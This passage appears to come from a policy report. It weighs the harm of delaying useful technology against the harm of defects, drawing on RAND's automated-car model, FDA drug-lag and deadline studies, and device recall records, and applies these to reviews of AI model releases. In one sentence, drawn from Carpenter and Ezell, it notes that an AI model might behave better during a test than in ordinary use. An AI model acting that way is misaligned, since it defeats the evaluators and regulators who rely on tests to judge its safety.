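*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND, compares letting the public use automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In this calculation, human drivers take the place of the earlier AI version.

Users of the model have to supply assumptions about how much people will drive, how fast automated cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and how quickly they will improve. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict any of these. They ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives than waiting in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term (RAND, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*,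 2017).

In one pair of scenarios, Americans can buy cars that are 10% safer in 2020. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by driving on public roads, so a long wait delays both the benefit and the improvement. If developers could quickly make cars much safer without wide use, waiting might cause few or no additional deaths, although RAND considers that implausible.

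The comparison also assumes that the car really is 10% safer, so it mostly measures delay harm and provides little information about p, the chance that the developer has overlooked something. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) reports that, according to earlier research, proving it by road tests before release would take decades or longer. Kalra also warned that public anger over a crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the end, and thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was running a company that developed automated vehicles at the time, and said that this had no influence on the report.

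Nine years later there are real figures for h0 and h1. By June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Multiplying the difference by the distance gives about 841 crashes avoided, which matches Waymo's figure. If people had driven those miles instead, those crashes would have been the delay harm.

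Independent researchers found a similar pattern in less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company had published its mileage, so nobody could calculate the same rates for Waymo's competitors.

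These figures support RAND's view that keeping a useful but imperfect technology off the road can do a great deal of harm. Airbags are an older example. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that in the United States airbags killed 320 people up to 2009 and frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

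But Waymo's record does not test RAND's bolder proposal to release cars that are only 10% safer. Waymo's cars did far better than that, and the company introduced them a few cities at a time, so an undiscovered fault would have reached fewer people at first. A good record is also weaker evidence about the next version than about the last one, since, as Koopman points out, any software update may introduce a serious problem that past miles did not reveal.

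## How researchers counted the cost of slow drug approval

Since the early 1970s, researchers have tried to count the people harmed while a regulator reviews a useful medicine. Critics call the extra wait "drug lag". The researchers' estimates run from about 1,200 American deaths for one delayed drug to as many as 100,000 for one delayed class of drugs. The larger figures depend heavily on how doctors would have used the drugs if they had been available sooner.

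### The law of 1962

From 1938, American companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and the drug was approved automatically unless the agency objected. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, and made companies wait for the FDA's approval. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, nearly all of them abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had already blocked thalidomide's approval under the old law.

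The average review then lengthened from seven months in 1962 to thirty months in 1967, according to *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation.

### Drugs the British had first

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain because Britain had similar medical standards but less strict regulators. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), he found that new drugs available only in Britain outnumbered those available only in the United States by nearly four to one.

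In *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna traced 180 drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971. By the end of that period, 77 were on sale only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Of the 82 sold in both countries, 43 reached Britain first, by an average of 2.8 years, and 25 reached the United States first, by an average of 2.4 years. The timing suggests that the law contributed to the American delay. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, drugs sold in both countries reached Americans an average of six months earlier than Britons in 1962–65, but 15 months later in 1966–71.

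The main objection is that a count of drugs is weak evidence of how patients fared, and Wardell and Lasagna accept that there were few reliable data on this under either system. The gap was wide for heart and lung drugs, but in cancer they could find no outstandingly good or bad drug that only one country had. The FDA was also not responsible for every delay, since they fault companies too for not pressing harder to sell safer potassium supplements in America.

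Wardell and Lasagna attempted one count of deaths. British doctors could prescribe nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that is much safer in overdose than barbiturates, five years before American doctors had an approved sleeping pill of the same type. Wardell and Lasagna took the 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills reported in the United States in two of those years and scaled them up to at least 3,700 over five years. Nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-pill use in New Zealand, so they reasoned that earlier approval could have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200. They also assumed that the drug would be vigorously promoted and officially encouraged. Econlib, an online economics encyclopedia, attributes to Wardell an estimate that the delay may have killed more than 3,700 people, but that figure is the estimated total number of deaths, not the preventable third.

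### Peltzman's missing drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to count the drugs that never appeared. In 1973 he compared the number of new drugs introduced each year after 1962 with the number that earlier market trends predicted, and found 16 a year instead of about 41. He used drug sales to put a price on the loss. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports Peltzman's results as a cost to consumers of $350–450 million, against benefits of $100 million. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, puts the net cost at $300–400 million a year and reports that Milton Friedman publicised the findings in a Newsweek column.

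Probably the most serious objection to Peltzman's analysis is that he blamed the law for the whole decline. Gieringer points out that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had a similar one. Thalidomide may also have made companies more careful even without a new law. Wardell's comparison with Britain partly answers this objection, because a shortage of good ideas or a general fear of side effects should have slowed Britain too. But the comparison mostly shows that Americans received existing drugs late, and provides little evidence of how many drugs were never developed.

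Peltzman also treated sales as a guide to health benefits, although worthless patent medicines had once sold extremely well. Gieringer therefore counted deaths instead. He took the fall in American death rates from diseases such as stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of it was due to new drugs. He estimated that delaying all those benefits by a year would cause 37,000 to 76,000 more deaths per decade. He calls the experts' figures "best guess" estimates, and concedes that delaying approval does not always delay the benefit by the same amount. Drugs for high blood pressure, for example, had been on sale for more than a decade before a public education campaign led to their wide use.

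### The beta-blocker figures

The most quoted death tolls concern beta-blockers, which reduce the heart's workload by blocking the effects of adrenaline. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did, and only for a few conditions. It also halted large clinical studies of the others for a time because of a suspicion that they caused tumours in mice. In November 1981 it approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers published the study it relied on.

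In the 1979 essay *Rx*, Wardell estimated that the beta-blocker practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally. Later writers multiplied a yearly figure by the length of the delay. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* starts from a higher yearly figure than Gieringer does.

| Source | Lives saved per year | Start of the delay | Deaths during the delay |
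|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer | 6,500–10,000 | Publication of the timolol study, 1981 | 4,000–5,800 |
| Gieringer | 6,500–10,000 | First clinical evidence, 1974 | 45,000–70,000 |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Up to 17,000 | Mid-1970s trials | Up to 100,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Counting from 1974 assumes that a good regulator would have acted on the first evidence, without waiting for a second trial to confirm it.

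All three calculations also assume that patients who need a drug take it once it is approved. American doctors could legally have prescribed propranolol to heart attack survivors throughout the delay, although Gieringer notes that they were usually reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use. Some eligible survivors were still not taking beta blockers 19 years after the timolol decision. UCSF's *Wider use of beta blockers after heart attacks could save thousands* (2000) reports a projection that giving the drugs to all eligible survivors would save more than 4,000 lives over 20 years. The multiplied totals are therefore better read as estimates of the lives an ideal health system might have saved than as counts of deaths caused by the FDA.

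Donald Kennedy, who ran the FDA in the late 1970s, defended the delay by arguing that many patients would take these drugs for years and that some of the drugs might cause cancer. Wardell replied that the danger was trivial compared with 10,000 deaths a year. For people who had just survived a heart attack, Wardell had the better argument, because their risk of dying soon was high. Kennedy's caution makes more sense for someone with mildly raised blood pressure who might take the drug for decades. Practolol did turn out to be harmful, though not in the way Kennedy feared. Gieringer lists about 1,000 injury claims in Britain.

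### Life-years calculated from sales

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines, such as reviewing 90% of the most urgent applications within six months. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to measure whether the faster reviews did more good than harm. This is the life-years study that the NBER summary describes. Philipson was senior economic adviser to the head of the FDA for part of the research period.

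In their model, a drug's value depends on its approval date (a), how many years it stays on the market (m) and its net benefit in each of those years (w):

value = βᵃ × (the sum of βᵗ × wₜ over the m years on the market)

The factor β is slightly below 1, so later benefits count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it is 1/1.03. A later approval date lowers the drug's value if w is positive, but is better if w is negative, because the drug then does net harm. In the model, a drug is either good in every year or bad in every year.

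Suppose a drug brings $100 million of benefit a year for 15 years. At a 3% annual discount rate, that is worth about $1.19 billion on the day of approval. Delaying approval by a year divides this value by 1.03, a loss of about $35 million. If the drug instead did $100 million of harm a year, the same delay would save about $35 million. The loss is much less than a full year's benefit because the model assumes the drug will be sold for just as long, starting a year later. But doctors may keep using a good drug indefinitely, in which case the delay loses a whole year of use and the model understates the harm.

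To find out how much time the law had saved, the researchers examined 662 drug approvals from 1979 to 2002. The average time to approval fell from 33.6 months in 1979–86 to 16.1 months in the last five years of the period. Before the law passed, approval times were falling by about 1.7% a year. Afterward they fell by 9–10% a year, then by about 5%. The researchers used these trends to estimate how long each drug's approval would have taken without the law.

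The researchers had sales figures for 284 drugs from 1998 to 2002, and filled in the other years from a typical 15-year pattern of drug sales. They then moved those sales to the later approval dates and calculated that the time saved was worth $18–31 billion. The range reflects different assumptions about how much patients gain beyond what they pay. About $11 billion of that value was extra profit for drug companies.

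Finally, Philipson and colleagues converted the money into life-years by dividing the $18–31 billion by $100,000, a common dollar value for a year of life, which gave 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. This figure comes from the division, not from observing patients live longer. The researchers call it an "equivalent", but people who repeat it can easily mistake it for a count of lives.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life-year. The same study also uses $300,000 per life-year, which cuts the gain by two thirds. The gain also includes company profits converted into life-years, and this table shows the patients' share separately.

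| Gain converted | Value | Life-years at $100,000 each | Life-years at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and companies, high case | $31 billion | 310,000 | 103,000 |
| Patients and companies, low case | $18 billion | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Patients only, high case | $19 billion | 190,000 | 63,000 |
| Patients only, low case | $7 billion | 70,000 | 23,000 |

The researchers also estimated that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They took nine drugs that companies had submitted after the law passed and later withdrawn for safety reasons, found 3,252 reported deaths, and added up the years those people could otherwise have expected to live. They call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the nine drugs helped nobody and that the FDA would never have approved them under the old system. But the estimate includes only deaths reported to the FDA,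 so the true loss could be higher if many deaths went unreported. It also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalisations that patients survived.

At the lower price per life-year, the gain exceeds 56,000 life-years in every row. At the higher price, the lowest total is barely above 56,000, and the lowest figure for patients alone is less than half that. The gains and losses also measure different things, since the study converts spending on drugs to get the gains and adds up reported deaths to get the losses. The study makes a reasonable case that faster review was worth a lot of money, but a much weaker case that it saved more years of life than it lost.

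In the published version, Eric Sun replaces Matthew Strobeck as a coauthor, and the low end of the estimated gain is lower. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates the gain at $14–31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. The estimated loss stayed at about 56,000 life-years.

### Victims nobody sees

Many of these writers think that delay persists because its victims are invisible. Wardell and Lasagna remark that if a new drug had killed as many people as the lack of a safe sleeping pill did, it would have been a major disaster, whereas deaths from failing to introduce a drug had "so far gone unremarked". The best evidence comes from Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner quoted in *Deadly Overcaution*. He could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, though hearings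 to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count.

A counterargument is that delay also damages an agency's reputation. By 1979 there had been eleven public inquiries into drug approval, and Wardell says most criticised delays. Congress held hearings on drug lag that year, and the FDA responded with a fast track for important drugs. In 1981 the Wall Street Journal ran an editorial on beta-blockers headed "100,000 Killed", and the FDA commissioner replied in a letter to the paper. After AIDS patients organised, the agency approved the drug AZT in 107 days.

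Schmidt's remark is consistent with the inquiries. The inquiries mostly blamed the FDA for being slow in general, while the hearings Schmidt complained about concerned particular drugs and the officials who had approved them. A reviewer deciding on a single application therefore had more to fear from approving it than from delaying it. The agency's leaders had to answer for the overall delays, and the 1992 deadlines passed some of that pressure on to reviewers.

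## What faster drug approval cost, and whether the drug evidence applies to AI

The deadlines Congress set for the FDA in 1992 shortened the wait for new drugs, but they may have made some decisions worse. Most studies that looked for extra safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline found some, though FDA officials found none in their own data. Drugs and AI models differ too much for the numbers to apply to AI, so this evidence is mainly a warning about hurried reviews.

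### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first of these studies in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. (Daniel Carpenter also co-wrote the paper on approval regulation for AI.) They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a severe new warning. According to CTV News, they included Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

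The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true increase could have been anywhere from slight to very large. Companies withdraw few drugs, so one or two cases can change the ratio a lot. Suppose companies withdraw 5 of 100 near-deadline drugs and 1 of 100 others, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. If one of the five actually belonged in the other group, the ratio would drop to about 2.

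The FDA replied with its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them. With so few withdrawals, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that deadlines do no harm, so the two sets of figures conflict less than the dispute suggests.

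*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline. Those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the rate then fell about twelvefold by month eight. Before the deadlines, approvals in month six had been unusually rare. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 until Congress shortened their deadline to ten months in 1997, when it moved to month ten. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

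The link to safety is less certain. In the larger study, which covered 337 drugs, those approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal, after adjustment for the disease, the drug's priority, the company's experience and other factors. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the study did not settle how big the effect is.

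Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs at the end of the review, when officials write the warnings on the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. A missed deadline also brings a quick and certain penalty, while the harm from a poor approval may take years to appear. But the researchers accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

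They also report that each safety withdrawal was associated with about 29,700 additional death reports, a figure they call only suggestive. That caution is warranted, because Philipson's team counted 3,252 reported deaths for nine withdrawn drugs, an average of about 360 each.

### Hard drugs or hurried reviewers?

FDA officials examined the question again in a study of 219 drugs, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Of these drugs, 11 had a safety withdrawal and 30 gained a severe warning. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports that the time between a drug's approval and its target date did not predict either outcome. The officials concluded that reviewers might be unable to foresee these problems from the data they receive. But with only 11 withdrawals, the study could easily have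 missed a real effect.

Downing, Shah and colleagues reached a different result in the same year, using a broader measure that included official safety announcements. Their abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, reports 123 safety events among 222 medicines. Medicines approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (interval 1.19 to 3.05). This is more believable than a fivefold increase, although many of the events were much less serious than a withdrawal.

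The same study found fewer than half as many safety events after reviews shorter than 200 days. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for long reviews in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*. They followed 560 medicines approved between 2001 and 2019, and the FDA later took safety action on 130 (23.2%). Among the more recent approvals, reviews of over 400 days were associated with a first safety action about six times sooner.

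Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug quickly, while a drug that raises concerns takes longer and may still cause problems after approval. A link between quick reviews and safer drugs therefore doesn't show that quick reviews make drugs safe. This also weakens the deadline studies, because reviewers may approve the easiest drugs well before the deadline and the harder ones just before it.

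*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this difficulty by studying informal deadlines that officials set for themselves. In data from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, about 19% of approvals came in December, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread. The researchers knew of no regulator with a formal year-end target. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but not the other way round. The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

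Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. To check whether companies were submitting riskier drugs in time for December approval, Cohen and colleagues looked at American drugs that would have been approved in December if reviewed on schedule. Those drugs had no more reports than others. The drugs approved in December were also no more novel, so hurried review is a more likely explanation than difficult drugs.

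Their estimate of the death toll is much rougher. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 reports, so a 20% excess is about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a reported death does not prove that the drug caused it. The researchers also could not measure how many patients the drugs helped, and they call the overall effect on welfare unclear. Laxer review may do good if regulators are generally too cautious, but that would not justify being laxer only in December.

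A deadline can therefore shorten the wait but worsen the decision. In the invented chatbot example, the ten-day review has a 45% chance of finding the flaw and a net gain of 1,700 serious harms prevented. If rushing to meet a deadline lowers that chance to 30%, the net gain falls to 800. That is better than the 30-day review, which has no net gain, but worse than a well-planned three-day review, which has a net gain of 1,500.

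### Less proof for deadlier diseases

Regulators could also save time by asking for less proof when patients have more to lose by waiting. A standard drug trial gives a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that drug regulators borrowed such thresholds from manufacturing, and that they take no account of how ill the patients are. They look instead for the threshold and trial size that together minimize the expected harm:

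P(useless) × c1 × (N × α + n) + P(effective) × c2 × N × (β + γ × n)

Here N is the number of patients the decision affects, and n is the number in each half of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The side effects of a useless drug do harm c1 to each patient, and going without an effective drug does harm c2. The last term, γ × n, is the harm of delay, since every extra participant holds up an effective drug for everyone else. With the value they chose for γ, adding 1,000 people to each half of a trial does as much harm as a 4% chance of rejecting an effective drug.

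In their 2015 paper, the researchers set c1 at 0.07 for all drugs and estimated c2 from American data on death and disability, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death).

| Disease | Severity (c2) | Best chance of approving a useless drug (α) | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
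| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the version published in 2019, Leah Isakov, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the optimal false-positive rate at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer drugs. By this measure, the usual 2.5% is slightly too lenient for prostate cancer and far too strict for pancreatic cancer, because a person dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a drug that fails.

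The calculation assumes that half of all tested drugs work, and if fewer do, the best thresholds are stricter. It also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, although a company's earlier trials would often show whether a particular drug is milder or more toxic. The FDA does not seem ready to give up a fixed standard. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first design method in the agency's new guidance is still to calibrate a trial to its false-positive rate.

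For an AI repair, the predecessor's harm rate replaces the disease's severity. The more often a chatbot feeds delusions, the less proof a fix should need. This substitution works well for simple repairs, which are unlikely to do great harm if they fail. For a model that is much better at hacking, c1 could be larger than anything on the medical scale, and nobody has the data to estimate it.

### What drug approval takes for granted

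Drug regulators can attempt such calculations because they usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have long been able to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval also depends on a clearly defined product, companies the regulator can identify, and the regulator's ability to see the tests and stop unapproved work. They doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions yet.

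A drug's molecule stays the same, so a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But companies keep changing their AI models, so an incident with one version may reveal little about the next. Testers also tend to check for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, an AI model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

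AI's risks can also spread in ways that a release decision doesn't control. An unapproved drug mostly sits on a shelf, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and a review that only decides when the public gets the model does nothing to prevent that. Other countries may also allow what one country forbids.

Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its requirements. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. That is a poor precedent for approving AI models quickly on a promise of later testing.

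They do not conclude that drug-style approval is impossible for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Review before sale came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. AI regulation could develop in the same way, but they warn that learning by experience works badly if an early mistake is catastrophic.

### The 2026 argument over an "FDA for AI"

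The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress in 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like system to weigh the risks and benefits of AI before large-scale release. Amodei's November 2026 proposal for mandatory testing closely resembles this. Supporters of this approach can cite an advantage that Carpenter and Ezell describe in drug regulation: a regulator can insist on good tests because a company needs the results to get its product approved.

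Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI because it invites political favouritism and suits a fast-moving technology badly. But in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an "FDA For AI"*, Londoño argues that the voluntary American scheme of June 2026 may be worse in practice. The FDA has an established procedure and must decide on technical grounds. By contrast, when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6, nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

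This is a strong objection to secrecy, and it matters for counting harms. Unless officials publish the danger they are worried about, outsiders cannot judge whether waiting two or three weeks could have reduced it.

Londoño argues less convincingly that the Fable case shows what happens to companies that refuse testing. By Londoño's own account, Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. The case suggests instead that cooperating gave the company little protection. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law with clear criteria and limits on officials' power. Amodei wants a law too, so much of their disagreement is over whether it should require testing before release.

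### Drugs and AI models compared

While a drug waits for approval, patients have only the treatments that already exist, and the regulator and the company can do little about the disease. An AI company, by contrast, controls the flawed version already in use and can often restrict it or patch around the flaw. A longer review is therefore easier to justify for AI, provided that the company takes one of these steps.

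Another difference, the speed of adoption, makes delay more harmful for AI. Doctors were slow to prescribe beta-blockers, but a company can move most of its chatbot's users to a new version within days. Multiplying the daily harm by the days of delay therefore gives a more accurate estimate for a chatbot than it did for beta-blockers, if the company has measured the daily harm properly.

The waits also differ greatly in length. Human trials of a drug typically last five to ten years, and the FDA's review of an ordinary drug then takes up to about ten months. The prominent AI delays of 2026 lasted weeks. But AI models are also replaced sooner. A drug may sell for 15 years or more, while OpenAI moves its "chat-latest" label to a new model every six to nine weeks. A ten-month review would leave the users of that label five to seven updates behind.

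Harm from a drug also takes much longer to discover than harm from an AI model. In the study by Downing and colleagues, half of the first safety events came more than 4.2 years after approval. An AI company can read reports of bad answers on the day of release, and OpenAI once completed a rollback about 24 hours after deciding on it. This speed is a good reason to accept a shorter review for a repair that runs on the company's own computers than for a drug. It does not justify a shorter review for a model that people have downloaded, which is harder to withdraw than a drug.

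Drug regulators have better evidence before release than AI testers do. They can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, and count how many died or recovered. AI testers can put the same thousand questions to the old and new versions in an afternoon, but they measure only the answers, not what happens to the people who receive them. A randomized trial among real users would be quick to set up, but it would still take time to learn whether those users were better off, especially if the harm is rare.

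The last difference between drugs and AI is who bears the risk, and it limits how far a severity-based standard can go. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the person who takes it, and a dying patient can reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of recovery. A chatbot user in distress might likewise accept the risk of a clumsy repair. But if the new version is also much better at hacking, the risk falls partly on hospitals and companies that get nothing from the repair, and the user cannot accept it for them.

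## Medical device recalls, and fixes that reached people late

Medical devices resemble AI models more than drugs do in that their makers keep changing them after they go on sale, often by changing the software. In the United States, many changes that fix defects count as recalls, so recall records are a rough guide to the defects that get past a review. The records rarely show how long a fix took to reach patients. Individual cases are more useful for that, and one of the best comes from aviation.

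### Two routes to market

The FDA, which regulates devices as well as drugs, sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the riskiest, includes implanted pacemakers, and Class III devices usually need full approval. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the maker must supply enough valid scientific evidence to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. That normally requires a clinical trial.

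Most moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* says this means the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes a comprehensive review of safety and performance data, but acknowledges that the standard is comparative, whereas full approval requires independent proof.

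Medical device clearance works much like the "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's code of practice for AI, but it doesn't require the older product's risks to be acceptable. A device maker can use an older device that has had a serious recall as its predicate, the product to which the new device is compared.

### What counts as a recall

A recall does not always take a product away. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists repairs, new labels and changed settings among the possible actions, and notes that a faulty implant may stay in the body if removing it is riskier. Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, and the FDA then assigns one of three classes:

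| Recall class | Danger from the device |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so class III covers the riskiest devices but the least serious recalls.

The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that a company can begin correcting a defective device before the agency has finished reviewing the recall plan. If the defect poses a risk to health, the company must report the correction within 10 working days of starting it. A repair that significantly changes a cleared device may still need a new clearance, although the FDA makes exceptions for most security patches and for changes it has approved in advance.

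### Which route lets more defects through

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had been cleared, 21 (19%) had full approval, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. They concluded that the process needed reform. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a later review of the research, adds that 13 of the 80 cleared devices belonged to the riskiest class, which is supposed to go through full approval. It also points out that clinical trials might have been too small to reveal the faults.

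The 71% figure is less damning than it looks, because nearly all devices reach the market through clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by counting recalls through 2019 among all devices that came to market between 2008 and 2017.

| | Cleared | Fully approved |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
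| Devices with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After adjusting for time on the market, fully approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared devices and 7.3 times the class I recall rate. Cleared devices still accounted for 97% of all recalls because there are so many of them.

Fully approved devices are more dangerous to begin with, and the FDA more often requires their makers to keep studying them after approval, so it would be wrong to conclude that clinical trials make devices less safe. A comparison of AI models could mislead in the same way. The models that receive the longest reviews will probably be the most capable, and they may have the most incidents even if the reviews do a lot of good.

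### When the older device is defective too

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that substantial equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new hazard and works at least as well as its predicate, the older product it is compared with. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be dangerous in the same way.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 cleared devices that had class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the predicates of 127, and 56 of those (44.1%) relied on a predicate that had a class I recall of its own. Devices descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

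A larger study by Everhart and colleagues, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, found a smaller effect. It covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a class I or II recall. Citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3-percentage-point higher chance of recall. Only 0.8% of the devices cited such predicates, and 93.9% cited none with an ongoing recall.

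Neither study proves that the new devices inherited the same fault. Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, which would lead to recalls in both generations. Still, a sixfold difference from matched controls is large enough to suggest that comparison with a recalled product is weak evidence of safety.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose each update passes if it causes at most 10% more harm than the version before it, because the tests cannot reliably detect a smaller difference. A chatbot that starts with 2 serious harms per million uses could reach 5.2 after ten updates that each passed. Comparing each update with the original version as well would reveal the increase.

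A company that repairs a recalled device may want to use the recalled version as the predicate, because that is the product the repaired device most resembles. Refusing every comparison with a defective product could therefore keep the worse version in service. Comparing a new version with its predecessor is the right way to decide whether switching reduces harm, but it cannot establish that either version is safe enough to keep running.

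### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled medical devices analyse scans or other medical data, and nearly all reach the American market through clearance. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, because each new device may rely on an older one that nobody tested thoroughly.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had recalls, with 182 recall events in total. Companies began 79 of these (43.4%) within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all cleared devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 events.

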